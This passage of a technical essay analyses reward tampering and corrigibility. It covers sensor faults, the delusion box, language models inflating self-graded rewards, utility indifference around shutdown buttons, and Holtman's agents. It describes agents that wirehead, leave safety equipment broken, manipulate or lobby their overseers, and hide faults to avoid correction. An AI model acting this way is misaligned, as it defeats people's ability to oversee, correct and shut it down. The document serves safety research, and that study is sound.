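Even with a good safe policy, the agent has to work out what that policy would have led to. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn this from experience if the causal mechanisms are learnable, stable and the same in both copies. For example, the agent can watch how a user corrects programs and infer how that user would have responded to the safe policy. But the designers still have to define some things in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that if an agent learns by asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent".

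The model must also specify which chance events the two copies share. Suppose lightning has a one in ten chance of swapping the values on any given day and has just done so, and the safe policy would have stayed in the depot without seeing anyone. If the model applies the same strike to both copies, the agent is certain that the values in the safe policy's program would have been swapped too, so it delivers rocks. If the model samples the weather independently for the second copy, the agent is 90% sure that the program there is intact, so it values each diamond at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and delivers diamonds. Both models make the same forecasts about real lightning, so the agent can't tell which is right by watching the weather.

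Drawing events afresh leads to the better result here, but it can remove a motive to repair. If the model also drew the user's wishes afresh for the second copy, the agent could learn nothing from the user's real correction about what the user would have done there, and the repair value in the 80% case would fall from +4 to 0. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, evidence passes between the copies only through beliefs about the starting state, so designers have to include in that state everything the copies should share. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this in one of their proofs by treating the human's ID check as a fact settled before the guest arrives.

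*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines when observed events influence a prediction of what would have happened otherwise. When they don't, the prediction is the same as one that ignores the observations. An agent may therefore learn nothing useful from repairing its sensor if its actual situation has little in common with any that the safe policy would have encountered.

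An agent can also plan for several causal models at once. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses upper and lower bounds on counterfactual probabilities instead of a single assumed model. The paper sampled 200 possible worlds within these bounds and simulated 10,000 courses of events in each. The robust policy's worst-case total reward was never lower than that of a policy based on one assumed model, although the single-model policy sometimes did better on average. The robust policy kept to the observed course when it couldn't guarantee an improvement.

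In the lightning example, a similarly cautious agent, one that maximized its worst case over the two models, would deliver nothing. Ten diamonds are worth −10 if the copies share the strike, and ten rocks are worth −8 if they don't.

### The career grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual learner on a small grid based on their example of the child who asks its parents for career advice. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1.

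The standard learner adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives both careers equal weight. The counterfactual learner's safe policy is to walk east to the mother, so its correct career is the one she would name. Her answer is also the standard for judging both learners. Both use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every action in every situation by trial and error. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

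| What the learner knows about the parents | Standard learner's process | Standard learner's own estimate | Standard learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
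| They agree, but on an unknown career | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard learner avoids both parents. Until it asks, it can count half of the banker's reward, so it takes the money even though it knows either parent would say "doctor".

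In the third row, the standard learner asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the learner then gets the wrong career. The counterfactual learner makes the longer trip to the mother because only her answer gives it the information it needs. When the parents are sure to agree, both learners ask the father.

The counterfactual learner's advantage depends on the mother being able to answer. Suppose that in the second row she had lost her voice before the run began. The safe policy would then have received no answer, so the learner would give both careers equal weight, take the money and get a true reward of −0.1, the same as the standard learner. It would have no reason to restore her voice, because that would not change what the safe policy would have heard.

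## When the broken part is the sensor that feeds the reward function

The calculations for current-reward-function, direct learning and counterfactual agents all assumed a working sensor. If a current-reward-function agent scores predicted readings instead of true states, at step k it maximizes the expected value of

R(O_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(O_m; Θ_k)

The agent can't change Θ_k, but each reading O_t depends on the sensor's condition C_t, so it can gain by making future readings score higher under its current reward function. On the graph, the path is A_1 → C_2 → O_2 → R_2. Claim 6 in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues is that a standard agent may have a motive to tamper with the input to its reward function. Protecting the reward function doesn't remove this motive, because the path doesn't pass through that function. A counterfactual agent has the same weakness if it applies the safe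 policy's reward function to its own real readings.

Suppose a vehicle has time for ten deliveries, and each succeeds with probability 0.8. A camera reports each success, and the reward function gives 1 for each report. With a working camera, the vehicle's expected total reward is 8. If the camera is stuck reporting success every time, the vehicle gets 10. The repair value is 8 − 10 = −2, so the vehicle has a reason to leave the camera broken. If the camera is stuck on "nothing delivered", the vehicle gets 0 and the repair value is +8. A restart that takes as long as one delivery leaves an expected total of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, so the vehicle restarts the camera.

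However, the vehicle gains from high readings whether or not they are accurate. If it could use the same time to tape a photograph of a delivered parcel over the lens, it would get 9. It would choose the photograph even over an instant restart, which is worth only 8. TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents make the same choices as a standard agent here, because the reward function never changes.

Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. If it tries to add a fifth fake object, all of them disappear. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If an accident had filled its view with fake rocks, the agent could clear them in one step, but it would then add four fake diamonds.

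### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study a general form of this problem. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. The agent writes a program for the box as part of each action, and at first the box passes everything through unchanged.

Their reinforcement learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r its average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 83% if r is 0.8. The agent can become that confident by exploring its surroundings.

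Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result for an agent that can always force the top reading of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1 per step on average. If the agent starts with honest work, it gets at most r now and at most 1 at each later step. Forcing the reading gives 1 at every step, so it is better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. By the same argument, if a step spent restoring a dead sensor earns less than 1 and the agent can still force the reading, it forces the reading instead of making the repair.

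They also tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward, so it controlled its own reward sensor. When Llama wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external grader. Control over the reward explains only part of this inflation, because models whose grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where its accuracy was 0.75.

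People can be reward sensors too, and they often see only part of what a system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that if people judge a system from partial views, ordinary training on their feedback favors the policies that look best to them. A vehicle trained this way would have a motive to leave a camera broken if the fault hid its mistakes from the people judging it.

Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the *knowledge-seeking* agent avoids using the box constantly. It values observations that rule out possible explanations of the world, and a box running the agent's own program reveals nothing new. This agent would also have a reason to repair a stuck sensor, whether the sensor was stuck on a high or a low reading. Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best basis for a general AI. *Model-based Utility Functions* replies that seeking knowledge is a very specialized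 goal, and that designers need a method that works for many tasks.

### Rewards based on true states or the full history

If the reward function could use the true state of the world, the sensor would matter to the agent only as a source of information. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of a system that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories a person should eat. The system's goal is the person's actual fitness, so better tracker software helps only because a more accurate step count leads to better recommendations.

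In the earlier example, the agent can deliver ten objects and gets +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. If it needs its camera to tell the two apart, a broken camera reduces its expected total from 10 to 0, so the repair value is +10. If the camera only counts objects after delivery, the repair value is 0, even if the designers rely on the count. The repair value is never negative for a part that, like this camera, only informs an agent acting alone.

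A working machine has no access to true states, but its reward function can use the full history of readings and actions. Everitt and colleagues show in their Claim 7 that if some deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random, reliably completes a task, then a history-based reward function exists for that task that avoids the tampering problem. The history includes what the agent had observed before each action, so the function can check whether the agent has followed that policy and give reward only as long as it has. In the grid with fake diamonds, this function would reward the agent only if it stepped up, then right, then stopped.

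For such a function to handle damage, the policy it checks must include the right response to damage. For a delivery vehicle, the policy might be to restart the receiver whenever the coordinates stay the same for a minute while the wheels are turning. If the vehicle drove on without restarting, it would get no more reward. It restarts the receiver because the function rewards that action, and it would do so even if restarts never worked. The repair value can be 0 even though the vehicle attempts the repair, because the vehicle can get full reward with a broken receiver by following the policy.

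A history-based function can detect tampering more easily than accidental damage, because the history includes the vehicle's own actions, such as wrapping its antenna in foil, while damage from a lightning strike can show up only in the receiver's readings. If the receiver gets stuck on the customer's coordinates just as the vehicle is due to arrive, the history may look exactly as it would after a real delivery, in which case no history-based function could distinguish the two. A policy that relies on the receiver would no longer be reliable either, so Claim 7 might not apply.

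Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a function that rewards only one policy isn't useful in practice, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier. Designers want a function that recognizes a completed task and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to complete it.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Hibbard's solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs. The agent learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and its utility is an average over what might have happened:

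u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, z is a possible course of hidden events, and u(h, z) is the utility if z is what happened. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges them reasonably happy. Watching a film doesn't affect this judgment, because he knows films are make-believe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that such a utility function still depends on the agent's whole history, because the model depends on that history.

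A vehicle that knows its receiver is stuck on the customer's coordinates learns nothing from the reading, so the reading doesn't raise its reward. If the vehicle doesn't know about the fault, it becomes confident that it has arrived and gets a reward it hasn't earned. Like any agent that doesn't know about a fault, it has no motive to make the repair.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the position of a switch. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overrode its sensor, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. By the same numbers, repairing a broken sensor would raise its average score by 0.375 per step.

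This motive depends on chance events that the agent needs to keep track of. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so repairing the sensor has no value. His argument also rests on two examples, not a general proof. The designers must describe what they want to reward, and the agent may fail to match this description to something in its learned model.

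Belief-based reward adds another part that can break, the predictive model that turns readings into beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from the first model to the second, a reward function that uses the first number will start to encourage the opposite behavior.

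Claims 8 and 9 of Everitt and colleagues concern the agent's predictive model rather than its sensor. Both assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A TI-considering agent may have a motive to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), while a suitably designed TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence it (Claim 9). A TI-considering agent may therefore protect its model even after a fault has reversed the model's numbers, while the TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to the repair, as with a damaged reward function.

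Everitt and colleagues conclude from Claim 9 that belief-based rewards solve the input-tampering problem if two conditions hold. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also keep track of the task, which can depend on whether the sensor is repairable. If a receiver is permanently stuck on the depot's coordinates, a model trained to predict its readings can be perfectly accurate without representing where the vehicle is. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view later and see the real diamonds, so keeping track of them helps its model predict what it will observe.

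### Proof of success or no proof of failure

With Hibbard's weighted average, damage that the agent knows about can't raise its expected reward. The same is true of a direct learning agent that computes its expected intended reward from its beliefs. But some other ways of rewarding beliefs give the agent a motive to keep a sensor broken.

In this invented example, a vehicle makes a delivery that it cannot retry and that succeeds with probability 0.8. Its reward depends only on b, the probability it assigns to having succeeded. If its sensor is broken, it cannot learn the result, so b stays at 0.8. If the sensor works, b rises to 1 with probability 0.8 and falls to 0 with probability 0.2.

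| Reward | Expected reward, sensor broken | Expected reward, sensor working | Repair value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 1 unless b is below 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| b² | 0.64 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| √b | 0.89 | 0.8 | −0.09 |

The vehicle delivers equally well in every case, and it knows whether the sensor is broken. Only the relation between belief and reward changes. If ρ(b) is the reward for belief b, and p is the probability of success, then

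repair value = p·ρ(1) + (1 − p)·ρ(0) − ρ(p)

The first two terms give the height, at p, of a straight line between the ends of the reward curve. The last term is the height of the curve itself. If the curve is *convex*, meaning that it bends upward like b², the line is never below it, so the repair value is never negative. If the curve is *concave*, like √b, the repair value is never positive. A working sensor spreads the vehicle's possible later beliefs further apart without making it more confident on average, because under Bayes' rule its average later belief must equal its present one.

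In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove a general version of this result for a person who decides how much another person will learn. Revealing everything is best for the first person if their payoff is convex in the second person's belief, and revealing nothing is best if it is concave. They note a close connection to research on people who have preferences about their own beliefs, and an agent with belief-based rewards has such preferences.

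Engineers sometimes use curved rewards on purpose. In the standard model of decisions with incomplete information, reward is linear in belief, as in the first row of the table. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, describes nonlinear rewards for systems that should reduce uncertainty, such as active sensors, and for systems that should increase it, such as those that protect privacy. One such reward is the distance between the belief and one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. With two outcomes, this is |2b − 1|, and the repair value in the example is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. A system that should increase uncertainty gets the negative of this reward, so its repair value is −0.4.

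The threshold rewards in the second and third rows are neither convex nor concave overall. They have different effects because 0.8 is below one threshold and above the other. In the second row, the vehicle gets a reward only if there is proof of success, so it needs the sensor. In the third, it gets the reward unless there is proof of failure, which a working sensor could supply. Everitt and colleagues recommend the second row's approach when they say a reward function need only give reward once it is clear that the agent has completed the task.

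For this to work, the threshold must be higher than any confidence the vehicle can reach without the sensor. If deliveries succeeded 97% of the time, a vehicle with a broken sensor would already meet the 0.95 threshold and get 1. With a working sensor, it would expect 0.97, so the repair value would be −0.03.

A threshold can also give the vehicle a motive to make the sensor slightly inaccurate. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor whose investigation reveals the full truth gets convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts.

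The vehicle could use the same method to meet the 0.95 threshold. If its sensor reported every success correctly but also reported about 21% of failures as successes, a report of success would raise its belief to 0.95. The vehicle would receive such reports about 84% of the time, so it would prefer this sensor to an accurate one, which gives it an expected reward of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.99, the best inaccurate sensor would give it less than 0.81.

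Requiring proof can also distort the choice of task. Suppose the vehicle can choose between a delivery that succeeds 90% of the time but leaves no evidence, and one that succeeds half the time and leaves clear evidence. With the 0.95 threshold, its expected reward is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so it chooses the second, even though that delivery is more likely to fail.

A chance to retry makes a working sensor more useful. Suppose the vehicle can return to the door for 0.1 less reward, and the second attempt also succeeds with probability 0.8. If its reward equals its belief, then with a broken sensor it does best by returning every time, and its expected reward is 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.86. With a working sensor, it returns only after a failure, and its expected reward is 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.94. The repair value rises from 0 to +0.08. If the vehicle instead gets 1 unless its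 belief is below 0.5, the repair value rises only from −0.2 to −0.06, so it still has a motive to leave the sensor broken.

### One sensor for the agent and the reward function

When rewards depend directly on readings, the agent's motive to tamper also depends on whether it uses the same sensor as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that sharing a sensor weakens this motive, because the agent may need accurate information to earn later rewards. The motive is stronger when the agent and the reward function use separate sensors.

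Suppose an agent has time to deliver ten objects, and its camera lens has a smear that the reward function counts as three extra diamonds. The smear also prevents the agent from telling diamonds from rocks until it has delivered them. With a clean lens, the agent delivers ten diamonds and gets 10. With the smear, it expects to deliver as many rocks as diamonds, which cancel out, so its expected total is 0 + 3 = 3. The repair value is +7, so the agent has a motive to clean the lens. If it had a second camera for finding objects, it could deliver ten diamonds despite the smear and get 10 + 3 = 13, and the repair value would be −3.

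Sharing the camera increases the repair value by 10, which is what the information is worth to the agent. A fault that inflates the reward more can outweigh this. If the reward function counted the smear as twelve diamonds, the agent would get 12 with only one camera and would leave the smear alone.

A shared sensor also gives no protection if the agent can separate the reward from the rest of the input. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent receives its reward together with other information, but it can program the delusion box to replace only the reward. It then gets the maximum reward and can still see the world. Their *goal-seeking* agent gets utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and their *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility by predicting its next observation. To use the box in this way, these two agents have to replace their observations, so they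 can no longer see the world.

Being blind is a disadvantage if the agent has to watch for threats. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's program. They expect that the goal-seeking agent may then pursue its goal honestly, or may first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, so that it can use the box for long enough. An agent may therefore need accurate readings only for a while. If the smear worth three diamonds appeared after the agent had picked up its last object, the repair value would be −3 even with a single camera.

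## Whether removing the motive to tamper removes the motive to repair

An agent has a motive to tamper with a part, or to repair it, only if a directed path runs from the agent's decisions through the part to the agent's utility. A designer who cuts every such path therefore removes both motives.

But a designer can often stop tampering without cutting every path. Everitt and colleagues distinguish incentives for direct control from incentives for information. An incentive for direct control requires a path from the part to the utility that doesn't pass through the agent's decision. An incentive for information comes from a path that does pass through the decision. The part must also be connected to the utility in some other way, so that observing it helps the agent choose. Every incentive to influence a part is at least one of these kinds, and some parts create both.

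An information path can give the agent a reason to repair a sensor only if the agent needs the information. In the paper's fitness-tracker example, the system receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from it. The estimate adds no information, so the system has no reason to repair it if it is faulty, and an analyst deletes its link to the decision before looking for paths. The paper's theorem covers a single decision. With several decisions, a path can also run through the agent's own later choices, and the result depends on whether those choices serve the agent's present objective.

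A design that cuts only the direct path can therefore keep a motive to repair:

- A standard agent has direct paths through its reward function and its sensor, so it can have a motive to repair either one or to tamper with it.
- A TI-considering agent is connected to its reward function only through its later choices, which it scores with its present function, so it protects that function even if it is damaged.
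- A TI-ignoring agent has no path through its reward function at all, and so no motive to tamper with it or repair it.
- A direct learning agent has only an information path through its data channel, so it has a motive to repair the channel when feedback could change what it does.
- A counterfactual agent has a motive to repair its reward function only if the repair would help it learn what the safe policy would have led to.
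- An agent with belief-based rewards uses its sensor for information, but the shape of its reward can give it a reason to remain uninformed.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for more than indifference. They list four requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
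2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

An indifferent agent may tolerate correction, but it has no tendency to repair anything. Soares and colleagues consider corrigibility so important that they would give up on a project that couldn't achieve it. They would also rather find a design in which the agent never has a motive to resist than create that motive and block the agent's options one by one. They compare the second approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

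"Corrigibility" mainly examines *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. In the paper's model, the agent takes a first action a_1, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. U_N is the utility function for normal operation, and U_S is the one for shutting down safely. Since the button determines which function applies, the button and its wiring are part of the agent's reward process.

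Switching from U_N to U_S without any adjustment creates a motive to control the button. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, the agent has a reason to leave a dead button dead. If shutdown is worth 20, it has a reason to repair the button and get somebody to press it. Utility indifference balances the two cases with an adjustment f:

- utility if nobody presses the button: U_N
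- utility if somebody presses it: U_S + f(a_1)
- f(a_1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a_1] − E[U_S | pressed; a_1]

The first term of f replaces the normal utility the agent loses by shutting down, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected total is then E[U_N | not pressed; a_1] whether or not the button is pressed, so before the press it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_N and believes nobody will press the button. After the press, f is a fixed number, and the agent chooses its second action to maximize U_S, so it shuts down.

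### Theorem 6 and the broken brake

Suppose a delivery vehicle uses its brake only when it shuts down, and the brake is broken. Repairing the brake would reduce the vehicle's normal utility by 0.01. Shutting down has a utility of 0 with a working brake and −1,000 without one, because the vehicle would roll into traffic.

| First action | Expected normal utility | Expected shutdown utility | Adjustment | Total if pressed | Total if not pressed |
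| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the brake broken | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Repair the brake | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.99 |

The vehicle leaves the brake broken. Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues shows that this happens no matter how little normal utility the repair would lose or how much shutdown utility it would gain. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, attributes this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Anything that makes a shutdown go worse increases the adjustment by the same amount, so the agent behaves as if it didn't care about the shutdown.

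Soares and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. They point out that this follows from requiring the agent to act exactly like a normal one until someone presses the button. Such an agent can't give up any normal utility for something that matters only afterwards. If the repair didn't affect normal utility, the agent would be indifferent to it and might or might not make it.

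Utility indifference can also give the agent a motive to leave the button faulty. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent's total depends only on what happens when the button is unpressed, so building the arm raises its expected total to 10, and the agent builds it.

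An accidental fault could press the button in place of the arm. If bad wiring pressed the button whenever the coin landed tails, the repair value would be 5 − 10 = −5, and the agent would leave the wiring alone. If the wiring pressed the button on heads, the repair value would be 5 − 0 = +5, and the agent would have a motive to fix it. The motive depends on whether the fault coincides with good or bad news, and people's ability to shut the agent down isn't part of the calculation.

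### Preparing for an instruction without influencing it

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a variant called *causal indifference*, which does give the vehicle a reason to repair its brake. Carey and Everitt describe it as maximizing a weighted combination of two imagined cases. With a weight w on shutdown, the agent maximizes

E[U_N | do(continue)] + w · E[U_S | do(shut down)]

The notation do(…) means that an outside intervention sets the instruction, regardless of what would normally cause it. The agent prepares for both instructions but ignores any effect its actions have on which one it receives. Its score is 10 − 1,000w if it leaves the brake broken and 9.99 if it repairs the brake, so it makes the repair if w is more than 0.00001.

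Carey and Everitt also compare the conditions under which each method guarantees shutdown instructability, their formal standard of human control. The guarantee for utility indifference requires that the agent can still obey a shutdown request after taking the first action that is best for normal operation. The vehicle fails this condition because its best first action is to leave the brake broken. The guarantee for causal indifference requires only that some policy obeys, and the vehicle has one that starts with repairing the brake. Both guarantees also assume that the agent's indifference doesn't stop people from recognizing when they should ask for a shutdown.

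This last assumption can fail when something other than the brake breaks. In their diagram, the main path is

D_1 → H → D_2 → S → U

D_1 is the agent's first decision, H is the human's request, D_2 is the agent's decision whether to obey, S is whether it shuts down, and U is the human's utility. Under causal indifference, the agent ignores the effect of D_1 on H but still takes the rest of the path into account. So the vehicle has a motive to repair parts that come after H, such as the brake or the receiver that picks up the request. It has no motive to repair a dashboard that shows people what it is doing, because the imagined request arrives whatever the dashboard shows. Carey and Everitt list this lack of incentive to inform people properly as a failing of the method.

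Whether the agent has a motive to repair the button's cable also depends on what the designer chooses as H. If H is the press of the button, the cable comes after H, and the agent has a motive to repair it. If H is the signal that reaches the agent's computer, the cable comes before H, and its repair value is 0.

In an appendix, Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifference fail. A human wants the agent to shut down half the time, and their instructions reflect what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation gives the agent some extra reward but sometimes keeps the human from asking for a shutdown they want. Under either method, the agent manipulates the human and then obeys the resulting instruction. The human's expected utility is −0.25, lower than if the agent had simply shut down. A broken dashboard that hid the vehicle's mistakes could mislead people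 in a similar way. Neither method would give the vehicle a reason to repair the dashboard if the repair took time away from deliveries.

Taylor raised other difficulties in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) and traced them to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability. The agent therefore ends up with strange beliefs about how button presses relate to people's intentions. In one case, people might resort to bombs if the button failed to depress. Taylor considered telling them not to, but thought this solution brittle and unrealistic.

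### Why Holtman's agent protects its reward function

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) contains a result that seems to contradict Theorem 6. The agent it describes has a similar adjustment but still has a motive to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function. The agent even protects the part of the function that applies only after somebody presses the button.

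The 2015 model places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can change it, whereas Holtman places it inside the world, where the agent or an accident can alter it. Holtman also makes the agent TI-considering.

This changes what the adjustment cancels. After a press, the agent's total in Holtman's model is

actual shutdown reward + normal reward an intact agent could have earned − shutdown reward an intact agent could earn

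An "intact agent" here is in the same physical situation as the actual agent but has an uncorrupted reward function. If the brake is broken, an intact agent would do as badly as the actual one, so both shutdown terms fall by 1,000 and the losses cancel. If lightning corrupts the shutdown part of the reward function, the actual agent does worse while an intact agent would still do well, so only the first term, the actual agent's, falls and the loss counts.

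Suppose the brake works, but a corrupted function would make the vehicle ignore it and receive a shutdown reward of −1,000. Preventing the corruption reduces the normal reward from 10 to 9.99. If p is the probability that somebody presses the button, the vehicle expects 10 − 1,000p without protection and 9.99 with it, so it protects the function if p is more than 0.00001. Holtman's proof compares two actions that differ only in that one changes the shutdown part of the function. The agent prefers to leave the function intact whenever there is any chance that somebody will press the button.

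Holtman's simulations confirm that the agent doesn't protect its equipment in the same way. The agent runs a factory that can build ten cars per time step. Petrol cars earn a reward of 2 each until people press a button to end their production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1. In one run, a physical process will disable electric car production at step ten. The agent can prevent this by building one fewer car at step three, but it doesn't. After people press the button, it builds electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the rest of the run.

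In another run, the agent stops production to upgrade its petrol line just before someone presses the button, although it will never use the upgrade. It invests as if nobody will press the button, even though it can predict exactly when someone will. It would presumably also repair a petrol line that was about to become useless. Holtman adds a penalty to make the agent preserve the equipment it needs after the button is pressed.

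The agent's incentive to protect its reward function also has limits. In one scenario, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the adjustment from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then spends some of its production capacity on lobbying people to press the button later. Holtman also assumes that the sensors work, so the result doesn't cover a broken car counter. Like any TI-considering agent, this one has a motive to prevent corruption but not to undo it.

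### Cutting the path on purpose

In later work, Holtman makes indifference a deliberate design goal. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a procedure for making an agent indifferent to any chosen variable that its decisions affect:

1. Draw a diagram of the world as the agent predicts it.
2. Find every path from its decisions through the variable to its utility.
3. Delete or re-route arrows until no such path remains.
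4. Have the agent work out the best action in the altered diagram and take that action in the real world.

The main example is an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can send it a new reward function. Without the alteration, the agent could make ten paperclips for a reward of 10, but it instead uses the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. It would start a fight for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman re-routes the arrows so that only the present signal from the terminal determines the reward at every future step. This is essentially the TI-ignoring design. The agent then makes paperclips and has no direct reason to interfere with what people enter.

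The agent also has no reason to repair the terminal, since a dead terminal affects only later signals. It may even destroy the terminal. Holtman points out that although the agent is indifferent to the signal, it could use the hardware for spare parts or melt it down to make more paperclips. The suggested precaution is to put the terminal far from the factory and give the agent a nearby supply of parts and metal that is easier to get. This matters just as much when the terminal is already broken, because a dismantled terminal can be much harder for people to repair than a loose cable.

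Planning in an altered world can also affect how the agent treats real people. Holtman describes simulations in which people in the agent's imagined world physically attack it because their terminal doesn't work. The agent's plans take these attacks into account even though the real people's terminal works.

### Broken without tampering

An analysis that looks only for tampering would miss most of these failures to repair. Under the 2021 definition by Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers only if it distorts its readings or violates the designers' conditions for relying on the reward function. An agent that merely keeps operating after lightning damages its sensor has done neither.

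If lightning swapped a TI-ignoring vehicle's reward values, the vehicle would deliver rocks all day. It would pass the tampering analysis because it wouldn't touch its program, avoid its users or keep engineers out, even though it would be doing the opposite of its task. A TI-considering vehicle with the same fault would fail if it dodged an engineer, since avoiding correction counts as tampering, but it would pass if no engineer came and it never called one.

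Designers could close part of this gap by making maintenance one of their conditions, but they have to think of this in advance. If they expect the program to match their intention only while the vehicle runs a daily check and reports errors, a vehicle that skips the check violates that condition.

### Leaving repairs to people

Some designers may not want the agent to make repairs. The access it needs to repair a part would also let it tamper with that part. It also needs a standard for what counts as working, and a corrupted reward function can supply the wrong one. If people seal the part and do all the maintenance themselves, an indifferent agent won't interfere. Orseau and Armstrong wanted much the same from their interruptible robots.

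A strong motive to preserve safety equipment has its own dangers. Soares and colleagues warn in a footnote against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what, because it might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman finds a similar problem with a large penalty for any change to the reward function. The agent might build elaborate defenses against very unlikely events such as giant meteorite strikes. An attacker could also demand two cars in exchange for not changing the function, and the agent would hand them over even if the threat was hardly credible.

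These are good reasons to limit how much an agent will give up for a repair, but they don't justify a limit of zero. Refusing to lose 0.01 to prevent a loss of 1,000 is a poor choice by almost any standard. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behavior, and leave the question open.

Their third requirement also allows the agent to report the fault and people to repair it. This avoids giving the agent access to the part, but indifference doesn't give it a motive to report either. If sending a message delays a delivery even slightly, an agent that gains nothing from the repair won't send it. Holtman expects advanced agents to call for help during an attack on their reward function if this makes the attack less likely to succeed. After a successful attack, a TI-considering agent may have a motive not to report it, because a report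 could bring an engineer who would change the function back.

If the agent neither repairs nor reports the fault, people have to find it themselves. A delivery company that checks every parcel can do this, but it is much harder when the system is complex or people rarely inspect its work. Soares and colleagues expect that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct unless those systems cooperate.

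## Giving an agent a reason to repair but none to break

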